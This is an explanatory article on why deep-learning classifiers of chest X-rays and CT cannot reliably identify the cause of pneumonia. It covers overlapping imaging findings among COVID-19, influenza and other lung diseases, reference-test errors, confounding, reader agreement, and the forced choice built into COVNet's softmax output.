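# Why a pattern learned from chest images does not establish a disease: overlap and confounding among pneumonia types in imaging AI

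## What a chest image shows and what a diagnosis of pneumonia requires

Pneumonia is an infection of the lung tissue. Microorganisms multiply in the alveoli, the small air sacs where blood takes up oxygen, and the sacs become inflamed and fill with fluid and cells. Patients typically cough, run a fever and feel short of breath. The disease killed more than two million people in 2021, according to a Global Burden of Disease estimate cited in the American Thoracic Society's *Treatment with Antibiotics and Steroids in Adults with Pneumonia* (2025).

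Doctors usually confirm suspected pneumonia with a chest image, and for about a decade researchers have trained deep-learning programs to read these images. In 2020, many groups published such programs as detectors of COVID-19, the disease caused by the virus SARS-CoV-2. The programs can detect the changes that pneumonia produces in an image. Identifying the disease that caused those changes is harder, partly because of what an image records and what doctors mean by "pneumonia".

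Bacteria, viruses and fungi can all cause pneumonia, alone or together. *Host-pathogen interaction in community-acquired pneumonia*, a review, lists the most common causes as the bacteria *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, *Haemophilus influenzae* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, along with influenza viruses, respiratory syncytial virus and SARS-CoV-2. Doctors also sort cases by where the patient fell ill. *Pneumonia* (Khan, Bajwa and Hussain, 2025) gives the usual scheme: community-acquired pneumonia (CAP) begins outside hospital, hospital-acquired pneumonia begins more than 48 hours after admission, and ventilator-acquired pneumonia begins after more than 48 hours on a breathing machine. This scheme helps a doctor guess which bacteria to treat, but it does not identify the bacterium responsible.

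### X-rays, CT scans and the words for what they show

A chest X-ray is a single flat image. The machine sends a beam through the body, and a detector on the far side records how much gets through. Air lets most of the beam pass and appears dark, while bone and fluid weaken it and appear pale. Structures along the same path overlap in the image, so a rib, the edge of the heart and a patch of inflamed lung can lie on top of one another. In computed tomography (CT), the scanner sends beams through the chest from many angles, and a computer reconstructs thin cross-sections that show these structures separately. CT costs more and takes longer, and an X-ray machine can be brought to the bedside, which was important in the isolation wards of 2020.

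Chest X-rays and CT differ greatly in what they reveal, though the exact size of the difference is uncertain. For its current guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), the American Thoracic Society pooled 11 studies of 939 patients who had both kinds of image, using CT as the reference standard. X-rays detected a median of 70% of the pneumonias and correctly ruled out pneumonia in a median of 55% of the patients without it. Across individual studies, the detection rate ranged from 16% to 94% and the rate of correctly ruling out pneumonia from 0% to 94%. These figures probably understate how well X-rays perform in everyday use, because a common reason to order a CT is a clear X-ray in a patient who seems to have pneumonia.

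Radiologists have a vocabulary for describing an image without explaining it. Bankier et al. (2024), in *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*, define an opacity as any area that weakens the beam more than normal. Two kinds of opacity come up constantly in work on pneumonia:

- **Ground-glass opacity** is a hazy area on CT through which the airways and vessels of the lung remain visible. The term belongs to CT only, and a radiologist needs sections no thicker than 1.5 millimetres to identify it accurately.
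- **Consolidation** is a denser area, where fluid or other material has replaced the air in the alveoli. On a CT scan without contrast dye it hides the vessels completely, although air-filled bronchi may still stand out inside it as dark branches.

Neither "ground-glass" nor "consolidation" implies a cause. Ground-glass can come from alveoli partly filled with fluid or cells, extra blood in the capillaries, fine scarring, one growth pattern of lung cancer, or several of these at once. *CT chest findings in patients infected with COVID-19* (Hefeda, 2020) notes that the material in a consolidation can be inflammatory fluid, blood or tumour cells. Bankier et al. class the word "infiltrate" as obsolete and advise against it, but NEJM Clinician, a reference site for doctors, still describes the diagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia as signs and symptoms plus "new infiltrates" on imaging.

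A single infection can produce ground-glass opacity and then consolidation. In COVID-19, according to Hefeda, ground-glass opacity is the earliest and most common sign, and consolidation usually appears 10 to 12 days after the first symptoms. Studies therefore found consolidation in 2% to 64% of patients, depending on how long they had been ill.

### Finding, pneumonia, cause

Suppose a CT scan shows a hazy patch at the base of one lung. A doctor could say that there is an opacity, that the patient has pneumonia, or that SARS-CoV-2 caused the pneumonia. These statements need different evidence, but people often treat them as the same, both in conversation and in the titles of papers.

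For the opacity, the image is enough. A competent reader, or a well-trained program, can establish it without knowing anything else about the patient.

To diagnose pneumonia, the American Thoracic Society asks for clinical signs and symptoms plus an image that confirms inflammation in the alveoli. Both are needed because cough and fever also occur in infections that never reach the alveoli, and a hazy patch in someone who feels well may be an old scar, a tumour or fluid from a failing heart. *The predictive value of the Systemic Inflammatory Response Index*, a study of elderly patients with influenza, applied Chinese criteria from 2016. The illness had to begin in the community, the image had to show a new change, and the patient needed at least one further sign, such as fever, a new cough or an abnormal white cell count. Doctors also had to exclude diseases that can look the same, among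 them tuberculosis, lung cancer, fluid on the lungs, pulmonary embolism and non-infectious inflammation. The study added another criterion for influenza A pneumonia.

Doctors revise pneumonia diagnoses even when they have seen both the image and the patient. Watkins (2024), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty in Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, discusses a study of 115 US veterans' hospitals in which the diagnosis at admission often differed from the one at discharge.

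Identifying the cause of pneumonia requires a test that detects the organism. For SARS-CoV-2, the standard test is RT-PCR (reverse transcriptase polymerase chain reaction). The laboratory converts any viral RNA in a sample, usually a nose or throat swab, into DNA, then repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of that DNA until there is enough to detect. Other viruses have similar tests. For bacteria, laboratories have traditionally grown cultures from sputum, which can take more than 48 hours.

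Doctors often never learn what caused a patient's pneumonia. In studies from before the COVID-19 pandemic, they found a bacterium in 11% of patients with community-acquired pneumonia, a virus in 23% and no organism in 62%, according to *Community-Acquired Pneumonia in Adults* (2022). The American Thoracic Society does not require an organism for the diagnosis of pneumonia because the tests miss too many. Khan and colleagues write that even a negative result on the newer panels, which look for dozens of organisms at once, does not exclude pneumonia.

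A positive test shows that an organism is present in the sample, but the doctor still has to judge whether that organism explains the state of the lung. In the 1918–1919 influenza epidemic, for example, pathologists found bacteria in the lung tissue of more than 90% of the people whose deaths they studied, so even a perfect test for the influenza virus would have missed the bacteria. The Society's panel concluded that no available combination of clinical, imaging and laboratory features reliably separates viral pneumonia from bacterial pneumonia or from a mixture of the two.

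A person can also be infected and have a normal chest scan. Hefeda cites a study in which 20 of 36 COVID-19 patients had a normal CT within two days of their first symptoms, so a clear scan at that stage is weak evidence that the virus is absent.

### The double use of "community-acquired pneumonia"

A person who catches SARS-CoV-2 at a family dinner and develops pneumonia has community-acquired pneumonia (CAP) under the American Thoracic Society's definition, which covers all viruses and explicitly includes SARS-CoV-2. The Society's treatment advice excludes pandemic-era COVID-19 pneumonia because the illness developed differently in those patients and they responded differently to drugs. This was partly because no one had been exposed to the virus before, and the Society expects the difference to fade as SARS-CoV-2 becomes one respiratory virus among others.

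Many AI papers use "community-acquired pneumonia" (CAP) more narrowly, to mean pneumonia from anything except SARS-CoV-2. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect COVID-19 and Community-acquired Pneumonia* (*Radiology*, 2020) names the two as if they were separate diseases, and its network sorts scans accordingly. CAP in such papers is a leftover group that can include influenza, pneumococcal infection and, unless the researchers required a positive organism test, many cases of unknown cause.

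### What a classifier returns, and how researchers grade it

A deep-learning classifier is a program that processes an image through successive layers of calculation, using adjustable values that often number in the millions. Researchers train it on images that already carry labels, such as "COVID-19", "CAP" (community-acquired pneumonia) and "no pneumonia". After each batch of images, a training procedure changes the values slightly to bring the program's output closer to the labels. Researchers don't specify which features of the image the program should use. Once trained, the program gives a new image a score between 0 and 1 for each label.

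To grade the classifier, researchers need something to count as the truth, which they call the reference test. For a COVID-19 label this is usually RT-PCR; for other labels it may be a radiologist's report or the diagnosis in the hospital record. They then compare the classifier's answers with it on scans that they kept out of training. The *Radiology* paper gives these counts for the label "CAP":

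| | Scans with the label "CAP" | All other scans |
|---|---|---|
| Network flagged "CAP" | 152 | 20 |
| Network did not flag "CAP" | 23 | 239 |
| Total | 175 | 259 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the disease that a test flags, here 152 of 175, or 87%. Specificity is the share of cases without the disease that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 239 of 259, or 92%. Both depend on the threshold, the score at which the researchers count a scan as flagged. If they lower the threshold, the network misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms.

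The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The network had an AUC of 0.95 for this label. Pairing each of the 175 "CAP" scans in the test set with each of the 259 other scans gives 45,325 pairs, and the "CAP" scan scored higher in about 43,000 of them.

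Errors in the reference test distort all of these figures, sometimes greatly. *The use of radiological imaging alongside reverse transcriptase PCR* (Naguib, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) describes a Chinese study of 1,014 people with suspected COVID-19, in which radiologists, not a program, read the CT scans. RT-PCR was positive in 601 people, and CT suggested COVID-19 in 583 of them, a sensitivity of 97%. Among the 413 people with a negative first RT-PCR, CT suggested COVID-19 in 308 and did not in 105, a specificity of 25%. But first swabs missed many infections (estimates of their sensitivity in early 2020 ran from 30% to 91%), and after a wider evaluation the researchers judged 147 of the 308 highly likely to have COVID-19 and another 103 probable. If all 250 were infected and the 105 were not, the same CT readings have a specificity of 105 of 163, or 64%. The true value is unknown,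 since some of the probable cases presumably had something else.

Even when a program performs well on a test set, three problems remain in using its score to make a diagnosis. The most basic is overlap. If influenza, COVID-19 and noninfectious inflammation can all fill the alveoli in much the same way, the image may not contain the information needed to distinguish them, however many scans the program trains on.

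Confounded data can hide this problem. A confounder is anything that correlates with the label in the data but isn't part of the disease. When researchers collect COVID-19 images from one group of hospitals and comparison images from another, the scanner make or the style of the markings on the film correlates with the label, and a network can score well by learning those.

A model's score also does not by itself give the probability that a patient has the disease, because that probability depends on how common the disease is. In the table, 152 of the 172 flagged scans were flagged correctly, but 40% of the scans in that test set were labeled "CAP". With the same sensitivity and specificity, most flags would be false alarms in a clinic where one patient in fifty has the disease.

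## Why different lung diseases look alike on X-ray and CT

The wall of an alveolus is thin enough for oxygen to cross, which also makes it easy to damage. It has air on one side, capillaries on the other, and a little supporting tissue, the interstitium, in between. Viruses, some drugs and radiation can all make this wall leak. Fluid and protein seep out of the capillaries, thicken the interstitium and enter the air space, and white blood cells follow. If capillaries tear, blood gets in too. During repair, connective tissue can grow into the air spaces, and some may remain as a scar. The lung has few other ways to respond to injury, so diseases that begin very differently produce the same small set of changes.

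Fluid can also build up without injury. When the left side of the heart pumps too weakly, blood backs up into the lungs, and the rising pressure pushes fluid out through intact capillary walls.

### What the scanner measures

A CT scanner measures how strongly each small block of the body weakens the X-ray beam, in Hounsfield units, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. In a thin-section scan, a block is roughly a millimetre across and an alveolus about a fifth of a millimetre, so each measurement is an average over many alveoli and their walls.

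A block of healthy lung that is 85% air and 15% tissue measures about −850, since tissue is close to water on this scale. If watery fluid replaces a third of the air, the number rises to about −567, and that part of the lung looks hazy. Blood is slightly denser than water, at around +50, so the same volume of blood would raise the number to about −553. But watery fluid filling an extra 1.4% of the block would do that too. The number depends on both the amount and the type of material, and since nobody knows the amount in advance, the number can't identify the material. A shallower breath before the scan can also shift the reading by more than this 14-unit difference.

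Fluid, pus, blood and tumour cells have similar densities, so neither ground-glass opacity (where they replace some of the air in the lung) nor consolidation (where they replace all of it) is enough to identify the cause. An X-ray averages density much more coarsely than CT, through the whole depth of the chest.

A single hazy patch is very weak evidence of its cause. A whole scan is more informative because it also shows the location and shape of the opacities and any other abnormalities in the chest. These features can differ between diseases because material reaches the air spaces by different routes. *Differences among COVID-19, Bronchopneumonia and Atypical Pneumonia* (Chrzan, Bociąga-Jasik and colleagues, 2021) describes how, in bronchopneumonia, bacteria inflame the smallest airways and patches of consolidation form around them, which on CT can resemble buds on a branching twig. In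 heart failure, fluid tends to collect around the hila, where the large vessels enter the lungs, and in the space between the lung and chest wall.

### The look-alikes of COVID-19

The CT pattern radiologists consider typical of COVID-19 is ground-glass opacity in both lungs, often in rounded patches, near the outer edges and toward the bottom of the lungs. Many other diseases can produce a similar pattern.

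**Influenza and other viral pneumonias** look the most like COVID-19. According to *A Comparative Systematic Review of COVID-19 and Influenza*, ground-glass opacity and a peripheral distribution are more common in COVID-19, and consolidation and nodules are more common in influenza. Still, the patterns overlap. In *Combining initial chest CT with clinical variables*, the opacities lay just under the lung surface in 19 of 24 COVID-19 patients, but also in 23 of the 64 influenza patients with abnormal scans. In *Differences in Clinical Characteristics and Chest Images*, none of the 31 patients with COVID-19 pneumonia had consolidation alone, compared with 35% of the 23 patients with influenza pneumonia. Rounded opacities appeared in 42% of the COVID-19 patients and 9% of the influenza patients. However, the COVID-19 patients were scanned a median of 10 days after their first symptoms, and the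 influenza patients after 2 days. Consolidation tends to appear late in COVID-19, so this delay probably doesn't explain why the influenza group had more of it, but it could explain other differences. The related coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS also produce ground-glass opacity, though more often in a single area of the lung.

Pneumocystis pneumonia is a fungal infection, mostly of people with weakened immune systems. It can fill both lungs with a haze called ground-glass opacity. The haze is slightly more common in the upper lobes and often leaves a clear rim under the lung surface. The infection may also produce cysts or a collapsed lung. In advanced cases the haze spreads throughout the lungs, and its distribution becomes less useful for diagnosis. An HIV test or a list of the patient's immunosuppressive drugs may then be more useful than the scan.

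Bacterial pneumonia is usually easier to tell apart. It tends to consolidate one segment of a lung, and it is more often accompanied by abscesses, enlarged lymph nodes and fluid around the lung (pleural effusion). But there are exceptions in both directions. *Diagnostic performance of chest CT in differentiating COVID-19* (Elmokadem, Bayoumi et al., 2021) shows the scan of a 38-year-old man with *Klebsiella* pneumonia, which was read as COVID-19 because of its peripheral ground-glass opacity. Atypical bacteria such as *Mycoplasma* often inflame the interstitium rather than fill the alveoli, which produces ground-glass opacity in both lungs, much as a virus does. A patient with COVID-19 can also develop a bacterial infection.

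Organizing pneumonia may be the hardest case, because it is a healing response rather than an infection. Plugs of connective tissue grow into the air spaces after an infection, a drug reaction or radiation. Sometimes doctors can find no cause and call it cryptogenic. It produces patchy ground glass and consolidation under the surface of both lower lobes. One of its best-known signs is the reversed halo, a hazy centre inside a ring of consolidation. Radiologists first described the sign in organizing pneumonia, but Bankier et al. class it as nonspecific, and Elmokadem and colleagues found it in 9 of 80 patients with COVID-19. Opacities that move around the lung between scans also suggest organizing pneumonia, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Differential diagnosis of coronavirus disease 2019 from community-acquired-pneumonia by computed tomography scan*, also saw "wandering" lesions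 in some of their COVID-19 patients.

Diagnosing **drug injury and radiation injury** depends mostly on the patient's history. Drug injury, often from chemotherapy, has no preferred site or distinctive appearance. Radiation pneumonitis, on which researchers have tested COVID-19 software, typically begins weeks to months after radiotherapy. The opacity often follows the path of the beam and has a straight edge that cuts across the normal divisions of the lung. A radiologist who knows the treatment plan has a strong clue, but without it the haze can be mistaken for an infection, especially when the treated area is at the edge of the lung.

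**Fluid from heart failure** spreads outward from the hila, thickens the partitions between the lung's small compartments and often comes with pleural effusion. **Bleeding into the alveoli** causes widespread haze that can shift between scans, sometimes crossed by fine lines in a pattern called crazy paving. Patients may cough up blood, which is a better clue than crazy paving. Elmokadem and colleagues found crazy paving in 19% of their COVID-19 patients and 21% of patients with other diseases.

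Ground glass can also come from allergic reactions to inhaled dust (hypersensitivity pneumonitis), a buildup of eosinophils (a type of white blood cell) in the lungs, and several slow inflammatory diseases of the interstitium. Doctors often recognise these from information that isn't in the image, such as the patient's job, a history of asthma or months of gradual breathlessness.

### How well radiologists tell them apart

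Elmokadem and colleagues tested radiologists on this problem without AI, using scans of 80 patients with COVID-19 confirmed by RT-PCR and 100 patients with other diseases. They found the other patients by searching their hospital's CT reports for ground-glass opacities, and kept only cases whose cause doctors had established by laboratory tests or by follow-up after treatment. These included 36 cases of viral pneumonia (15 of them influenza A), 15 of interstitial pneumonia, 10 of fluid from heart failure or other causes, and smaller numbers of most of the diseases above, but none of radiation injury.

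Three radiologists with more than ten years' experience read the scans without seeing patients' names, test results or medical histories. They used categories from the *Radiological Society of North America Expert Consensus Document*, published in March 2020. A scan with the typical pattern counted as COVID-19, and one with atypical or no signs counted as negative. If a scan was indeterminate, the radiologist reading it decided how to classify it.

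| Reader | COVID-19 scans flagged (of 80) | All other scans cleared (of 100) | Viral pneumonias cleared (of 36) | Nonviral diseases cleared (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 (86%) | 56 (56%) | 16 (44%) | 40 (63%) |
| 2 | 72 (90%) | 67 (67%) | 22 (61%) | 45 (70%) |
| 3 | 61 (76%) | 45 (45%) | 11 (31%) | 34 (53%) |

The three readers' sensitivity for COVID-19 ranged from 76% to 90%, and their specificity from 45% to 67%. When the comparison was limited to other viral pneumonias, specificity fell to between 31% and 61%. Reader 3 flagged 76% of the COVID-19 scans and 69% of the other viral ones, so a positive result from that reader hardly distinguished COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias. The percentages are rough because there were only 36 other viral cases, but all three readers mistook these for COVID-19 more often than they did the remaining non-COVID-19 scans.

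Elmokadem and colleagues note that their readers didn't know about heart disease, drug treatment or exposure to allergens, which is information that separates several of these diseases. The test therefore understates how well a radiologist can tell these diseases apart in a hospital, but it fairly represents what a person or program can do with the image alone.

### Why another study found much higher specificity

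Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Performance of radiologists in differentiating COVID-19 from viral pneumonia on chest CT*, reached a far more favourable result. They collected scans of 219 patients with COVID-19 and 205 with other viral pneumonias. Three Chinese radiologists read every scan, and four American radiologists joined them for an age-matched random sample of 58. In the sample, six of the seven readers had a specificity between 93% and 100%, and the seventh had a specificity of 7%.

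The sample was small. The reported percentages are consistent with 30 patients with COVID-19 and 28 without, so a specificity of 93% means two false positives. On the full set, the three Chinese readers had specificities of 94%, 88% and 24%, with sensitivities of 72%, 72% and 94% respectively. The early version of the paper concluded that radiologists had "high specificity but moderate sensitivity". The final version, *Performance of Radiologists in Differentiating COVID-19 from Non-COVID-19 Viral Pneumonia* (2020), instead reports "moderate to high accuracy", which fits these results better.

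Even so, two of the three readers of the full set did much better than anyone in the study by Elmokadem and colleagues. The comparison patients explain part of the difference in performance. The table gives the share of patients in each group who had each finding.

| Finding on CT | Elmokadem and colleagues: COVID-19 | Elmokadem and colleagues: other diseases | Bai and colleagues: COVID-19 | Bai and colleagues: other viruses |
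|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any ground-glass opacity | not given | 100% (by selection) | 91% | 68% |
| Peripheral distribution | 79% | 46% | 80% | 57% |
| Thickened vessels | 36% | 17% | 59% | 22% |
| Reversed halo | 11% | 3% | 11% | 1% |
| Pleural effusion | 5% | 32% | 4% | 39% |
| Enlarged lymph nodes | 0% | 12% | 3% | 10% |

The two studies are similar in most rows but differ greatly in ground glass, which every comparison patient had in one study and only about two-thirds had in the other. Scans without ground glass are easy to rule out.

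By a rough calculation, this could explain a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Suppose a reader correctly called negative all the comparison scans without ground glass (32%), and did the same for the other 68% at the rates that Elmokadem and colleagues measured for viral pneumonia, 31% to 61%. The specificity would be between 53% and 74%, still below 88% or 94%.

Several things could account for the rest. All the COVID-19 scans came from seven hospitals in the Chinese province of Hunan, and all the comparison scans came from one hospital in Rhode Island. Bai and colleagues removed names and shuffled the scans, but differences in scanners, scan settings or patients' build would remain visible, and the design does not rule out that readers responded to them. The researchers identified the comparison patients by a positive test for a respiratory virus within seven days of the scan, and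 they acknowledge that some may have had a bacterial infection as well, or another disease entirely. That might be why 39% of the comparison patients had pleural effusions.

Readers also differ in how readily they suspect COVID-19. In a study from a single hospital in Munich, *COVID-19 Pandemic and Upcoming Influenza Season* (Rueckel, Fink and colleagues, 2020), one specialist and two trainees read scans together and rated COVID-19 as not typical, possible or highly suspicious. When "possible" counted as positive, they caught up to 94% of the COVID-19 scans but also flagged 39% of the influenza scans. When only "highly suspicious" counted, specificity for the same readings rose to between 90% and 98%, but the readers missed 26% to 30% of the COVID-19 scans.

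Whichever threshold they used, they correctly classified about 80% to 85% of scans as COVID-19 or not. This is good evidence that the image contains some information about the cause, at least in spring 2020, when the virus was new and few people had any immunity. They correctly classified only 50% to 60% of scans as influenza or not, little better than guessing, so influenza apparently has a less distinctive pattern. The comparison was imperfect, though, because many of the influenza scans dated from 2018 and 2019, and Rueckel and colleagues suspect that those patients came to hospital later in their illness.

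The stage of illness also matters for COVID-19. According to HospiMedica's *Radiologists Accurately Differentiate Between COVID-19 and Other Atypical Pneumonias on Chest CT* (2021), radiologists at Heidelberg could tell COVID-19 from other atypical pneumonias, but did worse on scans from the early and late stages. A study that scans most of its patients in the middle of their illness will make COVID-19 look more distinctive than it is.

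Liu and colleagues' study is an example of how a comparison group can create a difference. They found ground-glass opacity in 85% of 165 patients with COVID-19 and 40% of 118 patients with other community-acquired pneumonia. But 129 of the COVID-19 patients were between 20 and 60 years old, compared with 18 of the others, who were mostly children and old people. The comparison group also had far more chronic lung disease, and 58% had scar-like strands in the lung, compared with 3% of the COVID-19 group. Liu and colleagues suggest using these strands to help exclude COVID-19, but the strands are mostly traces of earlier illness, and a 75-year-old with scarred lungs can still catch the virus.

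The poorest results come from *A COVID-19 risk score combining chest CT radiomics and clinical characteristics*, in which 130 Chinese radiologists read CT images without clinical information. The assistant and associate attending radiologists had a sensitivity of 23% to 30% and a specificity of 39% to 57%, which is worse than chance. They spent about three seconds on each image, so the result probably reflects the test conditions more than the limits of CT.

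### Measuring the ground glass

Radiologists judge by eye how much of an opacity is ground glass and how much is consolidation, but software can measure it. Chrzan and colleagues used a program that outlines the inflamed parts of both lungs and divides their volume into the two types, without identifying the disease. They ran it on 150 scans from a hospital in Kraków: 50 patients with COVID-19, 50 with bronchopneumonia and 50 with atypical pneumonia, a group that included viral infections and Pneumocystis.

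| | Ground glass as a share of inflamed volume (median) | Middle half of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical pneumonia | 89.85% | 81.22% to 94.89% |
| COVID-19 | 79.06% | 72.12% to 86.95% |
| Bronchopneumonia | 68.26% | 60.68% to 77.26% |

The differences between the groups were statistically significant but are of limited use for diagnosing a single patient. A scan with 84% ground glass would fit either the atypical or the COVID-19 group, and one with 75% would fit either the COVID-19 or the bronchopneumonia group.

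In most comparisons, ground glass is more typical of COVID-19 than of other viral infections, but Chrzan and colleagues found more of it in the atypical group. They point out that their COVID-19 patients were scanned at different stages, and that consolidation increases as the disease progresses. They also didn't match the groups for severity.

The true difference between the diseases may also be smaller than the one in the table, because the hospital had diagnosed two of the three groups partly from the images. Only the COVID-19 patients had positive PCR tests. Chrzan and colleagues describe atypical pneumonia as usually showing ground glass in both lungs, and bronchopneumonia as showing patches of consolidation. If the doctors who made the original diagnoses had the same expectations, they would have put patients in the atypical group because their images showed a lot of ground glass. For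 19 of the 50 atypical cases, the records named no organism.

### Consolidation in children

A study of children shows the same problem in a stronger form. Fremuth, Fremuthová and colleagues (2026), in *Lung ultrasound combined with C-reactive protein for identifying a bacterial component*, followed 160 children admitted to a Czech hospital with infections of the lower airways or lungs. Three senior paediatricians classified each child's infection as bacterial, viral or combined. X-rays showed consolidation in 17 of the 25 children with bacterial infections (68%), 30 of the 60 with combined infections (50%) and 2 of the 75 with viral infections (3%). Taken at face value, consolidation on an X-ray would nearly prove that bacteria were involved.

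But the paediatricians knew the X-ray findings when they made their diagnoses. Few of the children had a sample taken from deep in the lung, so most diagnoses were "probable". The study describes a probable bacterial infection as including consolidation or pleural effusion on the X-ray, together with marked inflammation and a compatible illness. A probable viral infection required an absence of evidence for bacteria. A child with a virus and a consolidated lung would therefore tend to be placed in the combined group, whatever the real cause. Fremuth and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called incorporation bias, in which the reference diagnosis depends partly on the test being evaluated.

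In a study of more than 2,000 children with pneumonia, consolidation appeared in 74% of bacterial cases and 54% of viral ones. Only 12% of the children with consolidation had bacterial pneumonia, while 96% of the children without consolidation did not have it. The absence of consolidation was therefore much more informative than its presence, partly because bacterial cases were uncommon.

Age may also have widened the gap in the Czech study. The median age was 8.2 years in the bacterial group and 11 months in the viral group, so the study partly compared schoolchildren with babies.

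The study's ultrasound results are slightly less exposed to the bias because the paediatricians didn't see them. Ultrasound showed a consolidation of at least 20 millimetres in 80% of the bacterial group, 76% of the combined group and 12% of the viral group. This is evidence that large consolidations go with the paediatricians' diagnosis of bacterial infection. It can't show whether bacteria were the cause, because the X-rays had already influenced the grouping and ultrasound detects many of the same consolidations.

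### How far readers agree on the findings

Everything so far assumes that a finding, such as consolidation, is a fact about the image. Two readers can disagree about that too. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. In *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*, Elemraid, Muller and colleagues (2014) compared the routine reports on 169 children's X-rays in northern England with a second reading by a specialist. Each X-ray was placed in one of four categories: lobar consolidation, patchy changes, changes around the hila, or normal. The two readings agreed on 132 X-rays, or 78%. If the labels in each set of readings had been shuffled at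 random, the two sets would have agreed on about 26%. Kappa is therefore (0.78 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or 0.70.

Agreement varied greatly by finding. The specialist disagreed with 1 of 48 first reports of lobar consolidation, but with 21 of 43 first reports of patchy changes. The specialist saw pleural effusion in 37 children, while the first reports mentioned it in 17 (kappa 0.57). The first readers knew the child's symptoms and the specialist hadn't seen their reports, so this compares two ordinary ways of reading an X-ray, with different information.

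In other studies, agreement between readers ranges from near perfect to very poor, depending on who reads the X-rays and what they look for. In the study by Fremuth and colleagues, two specialist radiologists using World Health Organization definitions reached a kappa of 0.87 for consolidation and 0.94 for effusion. In *Pediatric chest radiograph interpretation in a real-life setting*, kappa between radiologists and emergency paediatricians was 0.51 across 1,373 X-rays, and 0.39 for those taken after midnight. In *Inter-observer agreement in interpreting chest X-rays on children* (Bada, Carreazo and colleagues, 2007), three trainee paediatricians in Lima read 200 X-rays of wheezing children under two and were deliberately given no definitions. Their overall kappa was 0.2, but the study excluded lobar pneumonia, the easiest finding, so they saw only difficult cases.

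Training and shared definitions clearly help readers agree, but they still agree least on faint, patchy findings. *Reliability and validity of the World Health Organization reading standards*, a study from Kenya, found that on a repeat reading, readers often disagreed even with their own earlier judgments of these findings. Viral pneumonia often produces such findings. When a radiologist's report serves as the reference test for a classifier, this disagreement affects the labels, and the program learns from one reader's opinion of a shadow that another reader would have called normal.

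## How a network trained to name one pneumonia scores the others

Most classifiers published in 2020 gave every scan scores for only a short list of labels, which their designers fixed before training. They had no way to name a disease outside that list or to flag a scan as uncertain, as a radiologist can. The scores they give a patient with an unlisted disease depend partly on the arithmetic that produces them and partly on the scans used in training.

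### How COVNet turns a scan into three scores

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect COVID-19 and Community-acquired Pneumonia*, the source of the first section's worked example of sensitivity and specificity, describes a network called COVNet. Its three labels are "COVID-19", "CAP" (community-acquired pneumonia) and "non-pneumonia". According to Ridley's *AI differentiates COVID-19 from other pneumonia*, the researchers collected 1,296 COVID-19, 1,735 CAP and 1,325 non-pneumonia scans from six centres in China. The non-pneumonia group included healthy lungs as well as lungs with nodules, chronic inflammation, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and rarer conditions such as pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall.

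A separate program first outlines the lungs, which removes most of the surrounding body from the image. Each CT slice then goes through ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers. A layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across its input and records how well each spot matches them. Early layers respond to edges and fine texture, and later layers respond to larger patterns built from these. ResNet50 produces 2,048 numbers, called features, for each slice. COVNet applies the same ResNet50, with the same adjustable values, to every slice, so a patch of ground glass produces the same features whichever slice it appears in.

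COVNet must give one answer per scan, so it merges the slices by max-pooling. For each of the 2,048 features, it keeps only the highest value from any slice. A small lesion that appears in only three slices can therefore affect the result. But a feature counts the same whether it peaks in one slice or in sixty. The extent of the haze, and whether it lies toward the bottom of the lungs, can influence the result only indirectly, through what appears within single slices.

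The last layer computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 merged features for each label. Call these sums z₁ for COVID-19, z₂ for CAP and z₃ for non-pneumonia. They can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then converts them into scores between 0 and 1:

score for label j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Suppose a scan has sums of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives scores of 0.67 for COVID-19, 0.24 for CAP and 0.09 for non-pneumonia. Because of this division, the scores for any scan add up to 1, so at least one label always scores a third or more and no combination of scores can mean "none of these".

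The overall level of the sums also has no effect on the softmax scores. If the sums had been −8, −9 and −10, every exponential would have shrunk by the same factor and the scores would still be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So a scan that matches COVID-19 strongly and the other labels slightly less strongly can get the same scores as a scan that matches nothing well.

Training doesn't correct this. For each training scan, the procedure calculates a penalty, the negative logarithm of the score for the right label, and adjusts the network to reduce it. The penalty is 0.40 for a score of 0.67 and 0.01 for a score of 0.99, so training pushes the network toward confident answers. Every training scan belonged to one of the three groups, so an undecided answer never had the lowest penalty.

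Lung injury from a drug can produce ground-glass opacity in both lungs. If the trainers meant "pneumonia" to cover only infection, the right label would be "non-pneumonia". But most of the non-pneumonia scans showed clear lungs or a different kind of lesion, so a hazy lung is likely to score higher for one of the other two labels.

### Partial remedies for the forced choice

One remedy is to withhold a label when the highest score falls below some limit, such as 0.8. This helps with scans that lie between the trained labels, but not with a disease that was absent from training and closely resembles COVID-19, because its scans may score 0.95 for COVID-19.

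Researchers can also add labels. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm detects COVID-19, flu, other pneumonia* describes a network by Cheng Jin, Weixiang Chen, Yukun Cao and colleagues with separate labels for COVID-19, influenza, nonviral community-acquired pneumonia and healthy lungs. It outperformed five experienced radiologists and also did well on scans from outside sources. COVNet has no correct label for an influenza scan unless CAP counts as one, but this network does. It still has no labels for drug injury, radiation injury or bleeding.

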